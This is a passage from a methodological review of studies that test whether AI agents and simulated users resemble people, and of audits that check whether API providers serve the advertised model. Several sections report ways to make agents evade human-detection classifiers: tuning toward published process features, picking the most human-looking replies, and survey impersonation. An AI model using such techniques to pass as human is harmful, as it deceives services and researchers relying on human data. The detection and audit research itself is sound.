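The rule can also penalize ordinary behavior. In the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 45.1% of people cooperated, and ChatGPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions. Because slightly more people defected than cooperated, cooperation always loses to defection under the rule. ChatGPT-4 therefore won only 3.8% of draws, while an agent that always defected would never have lost.

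Each draw uses a single action, so the test also doesn't measure how a player's choices in different games are related. The 10,000 draws reuse the same 30 sessions per role, so they add no information about the chatbot beyond those sessions.

The personality results support a similarly limited claim, that ChatGPT-4 could pass as an individual person. On each of the five traits, its median score was higher than those of 32% to 63% of people. ChatGPT-3 scored lower on openness than 95% of people. Mei and colleagues argue that the narrower spread of the chatbots' actions in the games is uninformative because repeated sessions with one chatbot resemble repeated answers from one person. That is reasonable when testing whether a chatbot can pass as an individual, but not when testing whether it can stand in for a population.

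Later work applied other tests to similar data. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a GPT model passed a Turing test in every game. In the same experiment, the model gave significantly more than people did in the dictator game, accepted lower offers in the ultimatum game and took less risk in a game where players open boxes that may hide a bomb.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four people who wrote the 2023 comparison, measures the difference between whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For first-round play in the games, the best of 20 models was at a distance of 16.3 from people, compared with 2.0 for resampled human data. The lack of variety found in 2023 remains in the leading general-purpose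 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, averaged over nine tasks.

### Performance and process

Rmus and colleagues tested whether AI agents that do a task as well as people also do it in the same way. Their May 2026 experiment used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose among four decks of cards with different gains and losses. Performance is a single score. The process features, which describe how a player does the task, include how often the player stays with a deck after a win, how often they leave it after a loss, and how much they explore at the start.

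The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the data from 97. They also ran each of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through all the tasks 50 times. On each trial, the agent received a screenshot and returned an action, which software carried out in the browser.

Agents and people performed similarly on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a random forest to separate people from agents, using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the mean AUC.

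| Tasks | Process features | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matched performance | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 others | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The process features clearly identify these agents, even on tasks where performance scores don't. But the contrast between 0.88 and 0.55 overstates the advantage of process features in general. The researchers called a task "matched" if a Mann–Whitney test of performance gave a p-value of at least 0.05. The statistic in that test, divided by the number of agent–human pairs, is the AUC of the performance score. With 97 people and 150 runs, a nonsignificant result means this AUC lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. An AUC near 0.55 therefore results largely from how the researchers selected the tasks. On the other 17 tasks, the process features' AUC is only 0.07 higher than that of the performance score.

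A nonsignificant difference is also not enough to show that performance "matched". With these sample sizes, the test has 80% power only for differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more. The median difference on the matched tasks was 0.08, so performance was probably close on most of them. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have tested this directly.

Some process features measure performance in more detail. In a task where participants predict the next item in a sequence, these features are the accuracy at each of five difficulty levels and the slope of accuracy across levels. Agents and people with the same overall accuracy may differ on these features because they find different items hard. This difference in behavior is real, but it is not evidence that agents and people order their actions differently or react differently to errors.

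People and agents used the same interface, but their tasks differed. In one task, players uncover hidden numbers before deciding which of two rows has the higher average. The instructions told people they would lose points for every number they uncovered. The agents' prompt didn't mention this penalty, so unless they learned of it from the screenshots, they had less reason to stop early. This could affect the number of tiles uncovered, which is one of the process features. In a memory task, people saw colored squares flash on the screen, whereas the agents' prompt refers to one image with the squares and another without them. An agent that receives both images doesn't have to remember anything. Such differences may account for part of the 0.88, and rerunning the tasks with matched instructions would show how much.

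Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a human verification company. Two of them, Agrawal and Hardy, also wrote *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which presents a commercial service that recognizes people by their behavior. The finding that agents can be distinguished from people by their process is in the company's commercial interest, which makes replication by an independent team more valuable. The 150 runs also come from only three models, all released in 2025, so they can't support a claim about agents in general.

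### Agents tuned to look human

Rmus and colleagues also tested models they had tuned to reproduce human process features. They used three tasks that can be presented as text and a new classifier trained on data from people and untuned models. A run "passed" if the classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of being human. The table gives average pass rates for tuned models of five sizes.

| What the classifier examined | Tuned toward process features | Tuned to imitate single actions |
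|---|---|---|
| Features used in tuning | 66% | 42% |
| Other features of the same task | 39% | 34% |
| A task not used in tuning | 20% | 17% |

The three commercial agents passed in less than 8% of runs. Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million human choices from other experiments, passed in 44%. Tuning worked well on the features it targeted, but the tuned models did worse than Centaur on unfamiliar tasks. Publishing the complete list of features makes an auditor's test easier to pass without making agents behave more like people in general. There is no pass rate for real people, so it is unclear how far 66% falls short of theirs.

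The models that passed more often were not always closer to the human average. The largest model tuned toward process features passed in 90.5% of runs, although its features differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.40 standard deviations. The smallest passed in 74% of runs and differed by 0.06. A classifier that labels one run at a time can pass a model more often if its runs all fall well inside the region labeled human, even if they are not centered on the human average.

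### Identifying a respondent from a few answers

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, used only answers, not timings or mouse movements. They asked 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in human judgment. One question mentions the randomly drawn number 65 and then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Another asks how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people.

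After exclusions, the data contained 914 people and 2,574 sets of answers from 12 language models and one system designed to impersonate survey respondents. For each of these 13 sources, the researchers trained a random forest on the other 12 and most of the people, then tested it on the held-out source and the remaining people. The mean AUC was 0.993, and the lowest for any source was 0.982. The classifier could therefore distinguish people from models that were not in its training data, which is harder than distinguishing them from new runs of models that were. The AUC was still about 0.99 when the training data excluded all models from the same company as the tested one.

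With only the three most informative questions, the mean AUC was again 0.993. But at a threshold that catches 95% of the models' answer sets, the false alarm rate rose from 1.3% with 11 questions to 1.9% with three.

Each person answered all 11 questions in one sitting, but for most of the models' answer sets, the researchers asked each question in a separate call and combined the answers into rows. This difference probably matters little, because the AUC was still 0.983 for the impersonation system, which answered in continuous sessions with an invented persona and a memory of its earlier answers.

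Other choices made detection harder. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer one question directly in 90% of first attempts, so Dgani and colleagues repeated the question until they had 200 valid answers. They also removed an "I don't know" option from the impersonation system's prompt, because no person had used it and it would have identified the system. Some of the human participants may have used language models, which would also make the groups harder to separate.

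The evidence about deliberate imitation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The 12 ordinary models received only the questions, with no request to answer as a typical person would. Only the impersonation system was meant to seem human, and it ran on one older model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had tuned it against this classifier or these questions. Tuning on known features worked well in the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, so a fixed set of three questions would probably become unreliable soon after it was made public.

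### Whether populations agree

Some researchers want to know only whether a simulated population gives the same results as a human one. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that reconstructs published experiments and runs them with agents as participants. It currently has 12 classic studies, including one in which people's choices between two medical programs depend on whether the text describes lives saved or lives lost. The agents' results are compared with the published human results, so the comparison doesn't need records of individual human participants.

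The platform scores whether agents and people support the same conclusion. If π(people) is the probability, given the human data, that an effect exists, and π(agents) is the same probability given the agents' data, the basic agreement score is

π(people) × π(agents) + (1 − π(people)) × (1 − π(agents)).

If the human effect is practically certain and the agents' data put the probability of that effect at 0.13, the score is 0.13. When the human data put the probability at 0.5, the score is 0.5 whatever the agents do. A version of the score that accounts for the direction of an effect is low when agents show the opposite effect.

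The team's later paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), tested ten models with four kinds of prompt, using 6,588 simulated participants for each combination. Average agreement over the 12 studies ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Scores for single statistical tests varied more widely, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones. In the study of medical programs, agents often chose the safe option under both descriptions, whereas people switched options.

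More detailed prompts gave mixed results. Telling the model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 of 45 hypotheses and reduced it on another 15. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the average score by 0.034, and then adding a life story barely changed it.

Agents can also reproduce the effects found in people while giving different answers. If agents give estimates 20 points higher than people's in both conditions of an experiment, the difference between conditions is unchanged, even though the two sets of answers are easy to tell apart. Agents may also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of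 the effects that had not been significant in people.

Another approach is to test, for each question, whether the model's answers have the same distribution as people's. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, applied a permutation test to 498 survey questions on which people disagree strongly. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now long out of date, to answer as a member of various demographic groups. In every group, the test rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions for at least 75% of the questions, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. On questions where human opinion was more divided, the model failed to match more of the groups.

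Hong and colleagues prefer tests to distances because a distance has no natural threshold for "too different". But the share of rejected questions depends on how many answers the researchers collect, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Their second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of answers. It requires ordered options, so it suits a scale from "very safe" to "not at all safe" but not unordered choices.

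### Why the verdicts differ

The agent that always answers A can pass one of these tests and fail the others. It never loses under the rule of Mei and colleagues. It fails a permutation test of the share of A answers more than 99% of the time when the test compares 20 of its answers with one answer from each of 20 people. It also fails a test of experimental effects whenever a treatment changes people's answers, because its own answers never change.

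A classifier that has learned the agent's habit of always choosing A does better with each additional question. If half of people choose A on each question and their answers to different questions are independent, the AUC is 0.75 with one question, 0.94 with three and 0.9998 with eleven. People often give the typical answer to a question, but few give it every time. This may partly explain why a handful of questions was enough for Dgani and colleagues, while ChatGPT-4 looked human when judged on single actions in games.

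The experiments also differ in the models, prompts and people they used, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the choice of test matters. Better evidence comes from the GPT model that passed a Turing test in every game but differed significantly from people in several of them, because only the criterion changed. *BehaviorBench* gives similar evidence by ranking the same models on how well they match human distributions and how well they predict particular people's answers. Centaur ranked second of 20 models on the first measure and 18th on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth and third.

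Hullman and colleagues warn against using a match in one setting to justify replacing people with models in a related setting where no human data exist. The same caution applies when a model fails to match people. A classifier trained to tell paid online workers from a model may rely partly on differences that might also separate those workers from students or retirees. An experiment that compared two groups of people with each other and with the agent would show how much of the gap between people and the agent is specific to agents.

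## Comparisons with records of real users

Chat services, social networks and developer tools keep logs of ordinary use. An auditor can infer each person's goal from a log, give an agent the same goal, and compare the agent's traces with the recorded ones. The people in the log had their own goals and were not performing for an experimenter. A log can also supply thousands of traces at little cost, while most experiments have at most a few hundred participants.

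An auditor who uses records of real users can't control who the people were or what they were responding to. One person may have supplied many of the traces without the auditor knowing. The agent may also face a different assistant or post from the one the people reacted to. Logs don't record users' goals directly, so someone has to reconstruct them, usually with a language model.

### Distances between real and simulated chats

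Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulated users with people in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They worked in five steps:

1. They drew 5,000 English conversations in which people wanted computer code and 5,000 in which they wanted a piece of writing.
2. They gave each simulator a summary of the person's goal, written by GPT-4o, and had it chat with an assistant based on the model Qwen3.5-122B.
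3. A language model described the user's behavior in every conversation, real or simulated. The descriptions cover requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and the function of each message, such as asking, agreeing or thanking. They leave out the topic.
4. An embedding model turned each description into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the real and simulated vectors together into 500 groups.
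5. They compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each group, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 0.69 if no group contains both kinds.

The reference-to-reference baseline pairs each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table gives the divergence from real users for the baseline and five of the simulators.

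| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained as a simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained as a simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

UserLM-8b has the lowest score on writing, but its training data overlap with the conversations in the test.

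The baseline is almost entirely sampling noise. With k groups and n conversations on each side, two samples from one population differ by about (k − 1)/(4n) on average, which is 0.025 here. The best simulators therefore clearly differ from real users on coding. Their distance is about nine times the baseline, but that ratio depends on sample size because the baseline shrinks as the sample grows, so it would be misleading to say they are nine times further from real users than other people are.

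Mehri and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on the vectors for each simulator and task. Accuracy on held-out conversations ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%. They don't report how accurately a classifier could tell two groups of real users apart, which would serve as a control.

The classifier and the divergence sometimes rank simulators differently by how close they are to people. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower divergence than UserLM-8b, but the classifier recognizes it more often (96.4% against 90.9%). Grouping conversations discards much of the information that distinguishes Gemini's from people's. A judge who knew only which of the 500 groups a conversation belonged to could identify Gemini's conversations with at most about 84% accuracy.

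According to the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions on coding much as people do. But it rarely reproduced their terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. Its divergence was 0.126 for requests and 0.550 for communication style. The difference in style should matter much more to a developer training an assistant to handle curt or impatient users than to one testing whether a coding assistant copes with vague requests.

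A mixture of simulators can behave more like real users than any single simulator does. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226. The improvement is small, but it suggests that part of the divergence comes from a lack of variety within each model.

### Different assistants, descriptions and goals

The real users talked to ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer assistant. Users have less to correct and more reason to say thanks when an assistant makes fewer mistakes, so the newer assistant may account for some of the simulated users' extra gratitude. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this confound, but none of their main robustness checks changes the assistant. The baseline doesn't control for it either, because it compares two groups of people who had all used the older assistants.

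Differences between simulators are safer to interpret because all 24 talked to the same assistant. To estimate how much the assistant matters, an auditor could compare real users of ChatGPT with real users of GPT-4. The auditor could also compare only opening messages, which people write before the assistant has replied, or give the simulator the first part of a real conversation and compare its next message with the person's.

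The second confound is that a language model wrote the descriptions. It was the same Qwen model that acted as the assistant and as one of the simulators. If this model tends to describe machine-written messages in its own set phrases, the measured gap will be too large. Several checks bear on the method, but only some of them on this problem:

- **Other embedding models, clustering methods and numbers of groups.** The simulators' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.87 or more for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These checks all start from the same descriptions, so they can't reveal a bias in how the model wrote them.
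- **Human judgments.** Fifteen graduate students saw sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, against 33% by guessing. This shows that the groups are meaningful. The students compared descriptions with each other, not with the conversations, so the result says nothing about whether the descriptions are accurate.
- **Raw text.** When the researchers embedded the conversations themselves, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054.

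Mehri and colleagues attribute the low divergence on raw text to shared topics. This is plausible because each simulated conversation has the same goal as a real one, and embeddings of raw text are likely to reflect topic more than manner. But the raw-text comparison can't rule out that the model that wrote the descriptions exaggerated the difference. The most direct test would be to have a different model write them. The ranking of simulators also changes with the method. On coding, UserLM-8b ranked seventh of 24 when the comparison used descriptions and last when it used raw conversations.

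Goals taken from a log also reflect hindsight, because a summary of a whole conversation includes wishes that the person formed along the way. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who replay recorded work sessions with new agents, describe a person who accepted a Colombian voice for a voice assistant, had trouble with it, and later asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice the first time the subject came up. In another session, the original agent had proposed two particular speech models, and the summary listed them as the user's own requirements. The way an auditor prepares the instructions can therefore make simulated users look unusually decisive or expert.

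The people in a log may also be unrepresentative. WildChat's users reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they probably include an unusually large number of developers. An agent that matched them perfectly could still be a poor model of a bank's customers.

### Imitating replies on social media

Social media logs contain many messages from each person, so an auditor can also ask a model to imitate particular people. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues did this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, where nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts in the style of particular users. Eight of the models had four to eight billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The data included 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of a political forum on Reddit, and 59 groups of similar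 accounts on Bluesky.

The models first received only a description of the user, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. A classifier based on the language model BERT then separated the models' replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy, for every model and platform. The researchers tried several ways of making the replies harder to detect:

| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
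|---|---|
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down by about 2 to 6 percentage points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Down by a further 2 to 10 points |
| Training the model on users' replies | Mixed, and sometimes up |
| Writing 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking | Usually down by 5 to 10 points |

After these steps, accuracy was generally between 70% and 80%. Examples of a user's writing helped more than a description of it. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how detectable current models are.

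Two differences between the human and model messages confound the comparison. The models had to write a single sentence, while people had no such limit. Word count was among the classifier's most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit, so the one-sentence instruction may explain part of its initial accuracy. The human messages in the classifier's data were also a random sample of users' replies, so many of them responded to different posts from the ones the models saw. A matched comparison would use each person's reply to the post the model saw and set the same length limit for both.

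Pagan and colleagues tested 194 topic categories to find out which subjects and emotions differed, with a correction for the false discovery rate. Before optimization, Reddit had the most significant differences and Bluesky the fewest. This may only reflect sample size, since the data included 9,840 human replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and 1,180 from Bluesky. The test also assumes independent replies, but each user supplied 20, so some of the significant results may be false positives. Comparisons between models on the same platform avoid the sample-size problem. In these comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for the classifier to detect, but also among those that differed from people in the most categories.

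AI replies that were harder to detect were less like what the person had written. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two replies, which is 1 for identical meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. With the prompts and training that best evaded the classifier, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

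Pagan and colleagues picked one of 20 candidate replies for its human style and one for its similarity to the person's real reply. The two choices were the same reply in 5% to 10% of cases. Unrelated criteria would pick the same reply in 5% of cases, and opposed criteria in fewer. So a reply's style seems almost unrelated to whether its content is right, and an auditor has to measure both. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that sounding human and meaning what a person meant are competing goals. It is also unclear how similar a generated reply could be to the real one, because one person might answer the same post quite differently on another day.

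### Planting known faults

A simulator's high score is reassuring only if a bad simulator would score lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding faults to simulated users. They started from recorded sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games, documents and other products. For each session they built a profile of the person and had a simulated user replay the session with a new agent. They then repeated the replay with one fault added, keeping the opening message, files and agent the same.

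| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | What it mainly distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work | Comparison of agents |
| Inherited dissatisfaction | Keeps demanding corrections because the real user disliked the original agent | Comparison of agents |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts products with errors or missing parts | Population |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half the real user's number of turns | Population |
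| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Population |
| Wrong goal | Steers the agent toward a different product | Individual |
| Lost constraints | Forgets requirements that the opening message doesn't mention | Individual |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style | Individual |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses errors and proposes fixes for the agent | Individual |
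| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message | Individual |

The researchers applied five evaluation suites, each a set of scores for judging simulators, to the damaged and undamaged replays. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the damaged replays. The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults, the suites adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six, and the one from VISTA detected five. The index that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had used for simulated customers detected none.

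The perfect result is somewhat less convincing because the same team designed the faults and the winning suite. Counting a fault as caught if any one score falls also favors suites with many scores over the index that caught nothing, which is a single score, because each additional score is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who copies this method should also compare two sets of undamaged replays to measure how often a suite gives false alarms.

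Some verdicts were also close. To detect favoritism, the researchers ranked nine agents by simulated users' satisfaction and compared this ranking with one based on real users. Favoritism lowered the agreement between the rankings, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.04 in their own suite (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). In the suite from SimulatorArena, agreement fell by 0.03, but the interval just included zero, so the fault counted as missed. A second analysis gives better evidence that the researchers' suite has a real advantage. When every replay with the favored agent was damaged, their ranking score separated damaged from undamaged sets with an AUC of 0.99, while the best score from any other suite reached 0.64.

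Detecting a fault across many replays is much easier than recognizing a single bad replay. For the five faults that affect individuals, the best score in the researchers' suite distinguished damaged from undamaged replays with an AUC of only 0.62. A cutoff that let through 5% of the damaged replays kept just 10% of the good ones. People also found the task hard, identifying the damaged replay in 56% of pairs. A suite that caught all ten faults may therefore be useful for choosing a simulator but not for removing bad sessions from its output.

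### Matching the population and failing the individual

The wrong-goal fault shows that a simulated population can resemble real users overall even when its individual members pursue the wrong goal. The population-level scores compare how often users report bugs or ask for changes, how long their sessions and messages are, how they react to errors, and how much of the information they provide. None of these scores fell reliably when the fault was present. This makes sense because someone who wants a court petition and someone who wants a case report may send similar numbers of messages and complain equally often.

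A trace-level score compares each replay with the session of the person it represents. The share of replays that kept to the original goal was 26 percentage points lower with the fault (interval 22 to 31). No statistic that pools the users before comparing them could be relied on to find this, even with unlimited data.

Simulated users make the same mistake without any planted fault. One real user wanted a YouTube channel made entirely with free AI tools and chose alternate history as its subject. In a replay with no planted fault, the simulated user chose internet mysteries and then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. Two existing scores for faithfulness to the user's goals gave this replay full marks, probably because it was still about building a YouTube channel. The researchers' own score, which compares the replay with the real session, classified it as a major change of goal.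 Trace-level scores can therefore also fail if the goal is defined too broadly.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then scored six undamaged simulators on 351 sessions from 348 people. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
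| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

MIMESIS-9B and the simulator from τ²-bench, a test of tool-using agents, match the population equally well, but MIMESIS-9B matches individual users much less closely. Terra has the highest individual score but one of the lowest population scores. It included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, which changes the overall pattern of behavior but not the goal of any session.

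SimulatorArena's ranking of the nine agents was closest to the reference ranking. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. SimulatorArena didn't lead on either kind of fidelity, but with so few agents, this is only weak evidence that fidelity matters little for ranking. The reference ranking also depends on a language model's labels for real users' reactions, and the same model labeled the simulated users' reactions. If it mislabels some kinds of feedback, the reference and simulator rankings may share the error.

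A simulator can also fail in the opposite way, doing well on individual items but poorly as a population. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* placed about 268,000 Amazon reviewers and simulated shoppers, each based on a real reviewer's history, in the same space of preferences. The simulated shoppers ranked products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but they were so similar to each other that they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real reviewers' range of preferences. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found an extreme case in tests of where people first click on a page. When a model played many different people one at a time, it chose an average of only 1.16 different options per test. Its answers were closer to the real clicks when it was asked to answer for the whole population at once.

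In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model that followed its assigned personas least closely was also the furthest from the human population. Following personas less closely therefore doesn't by itself restore the variety found in that population.

To check whether a trace-level score measures resemblance to a specific person, an auditor can score each replay twice, once against the record of the person it represents and once against the record of a randomly chosen person who did a similar task. If the two scores are about the same, the measure reflects only what users have in common.

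## Audits of deployed models against a reference model

When the reference is a trusted copy of a model or an earlier version of the same service, an auditor can easily draw thousands of reference samples. The auditor can also alter a copy, for example by compressing it, and measure how often a test detects the change. Auditors can rarely do either when the reference population is made up of people.

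### Compressed models and commercial services

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these audits by comparing, for each prompt, the texts that a service returns with texts generated from the model's published weights. They used the MMD with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts match. In their main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and they compared an average of ten texts per prompt from each side, each up to 50 tokens long. They altered the model by compressing it at one of three levels or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test detected these changes with a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level.

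That median covers very different cases. The table gives the power for some of the planted changes.

| Model | 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

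The test was worst at detecting half-precision weights, which store each number in 16 bits instead of 32. Its power rose only slowly with more texts, while other tests could eventually detect the change every time. Half precision probably alters texts mostly in ways that the Hamming kernel misses.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited different providers' versions of four Llama models, 31 endpoints in total. Running a model at half precision is common, so an endpoint failed only if its texts differed both from those generated by the full-precision weights and from those generated by the half-precision weights. Eleven failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, the texts from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of the published weights as texts from a different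 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A pass is weaker evidence for the smaller models. The audit has less power to detect differences because providers return characters instead of tokens and because an endpoint must differ from both references to fail. In tests on the researchers' own altered copies, the full audit always caught 4-bit compression. It caught 8-bit compression of the two 70B models at least 92% of the time, but only 12% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B and never for Llama-3 8B. A provider serving an 8-bit Llama-3 8B would almost certainly have passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team shared no results with any audited provider before publication.

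### Why a second team found much less power

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test in almost the same setting, with 25 Wikipedia fragments, 50-token texts and a 5% significance level. For compressed versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it would flag a model identical to the reference.

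Comparing the results model by model removes much of the disagreement. The median of 77.4% includes 4-bit compression and watermarks, which are often easy to detect. For 8-bit compression alone, Gao and colleagues also found almost no power on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, and both teams could detect it in 70B models. Of the models in the table, only Llama-3 8B and, to a lesser extent, Mistral 7B had power for 8-bit compression that is hard to reconcile with a figure below 0.2.

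The choice of prompts could explain even that. When Gao and colleagues used only French or only Spanish fragments, the test detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 8B every time. It detected the compression 11% of the time with only English fragments, 24% with only Russian and 27% with only German. A random set of 25 fragments with few in French or Spanish could therefore give much lower power than another set. The number of texts per prompt also matters. Increasing it from ten to 50 raised the power from 0.30 to 0.96 in a character-by-character comparison for the same model and compression. The method of calculating p-values is a less likely cause, because shuffling labels, as Cai and colleagues did, made little difference to power in Gao's experiments.

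Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in serving software, the programs that run a model for customers, can cause false alarms. As an example, they say the measured distance can be large even for a reputable provider such as Together AI. This is weak evidence because they give no false-alarm rate, and Together had disclosed that it compressed some models, so part of the distance may reflect real changes to the models.

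A separate check supports their concern better. They had Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B always choose the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable. Across 100 prompts, no answer from a commercial service exactly matched the answer from their own computers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

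### Ranking each response against the reference

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the reference model to judge how typical each response is:

1. Send 100 different prompts to the service, once each.
2. Run the reference model 100 times on every prompt.
3. Score each response. At every token, find that token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of the ranks.
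4. Find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt. If it is higher than 30 of them, the result is 0.30. A random draw breaks ties.
5. Test whether the 100 results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its response is equally likely to have any rank among the reference responses, so the ranks should be uniformly distributed. The service only has to return text, but the auditor needs a local copy of the reference model that gives token probabilities, which limits the test to models with published weights. The test also reduces each response to a single score, so it can't detect a change that doesn't alter the distribution of scores.

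Mixing genuine responses with a substitute model's lowers the power of all these tests, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over every share of substituted responses, from none to all. For 4-bit compression, the rank test's average power was 0.64 on Llama-3.2 3B, 0.59 on Mistral 7B and 0.39 on Gemma-2 9B. The Hamming test's was 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit compression of Gemma or Mistral. Both tests used 100 responses from the service, but the Hamming test took them from only ten prompts, so some of the rank test's advantage may come from covering more prompts.

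### Testing which tools an agent chooses

*AgentProv*, from September 2026, compares actions instead of text. Each probe gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could do the job, such as three calendar services. The tool descriptions are similar in length and structure, and the tools appear in random order, so that neither the descriptions nor the order makes one tool stand out. The auditor records which tool the model picks, with separate categories for picking no tool and for a malformed call.

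The full test has 20 probes with 50 samples each, or 1,000 requests per service. Its statistic is the squared MMD, which here is the sum of the squared differences between the service's choice frequencies and the reference model's. The p-value comes from shuffling the service and reference labels within each probe.

The researchers compared 36 open models with one another. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. The test also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models without a false alarm. Replacing the tools' names with random neutral ones did not change the verdicts on a subset of 12 models, so the test doesn't depend on a model's tendency to choose familiar brands.

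The table gives the share of the 630 pairs that the test rejected with smaller budgets.

| Probes | 5 samples each | 10 samples each | 25 samples each | 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 66% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |

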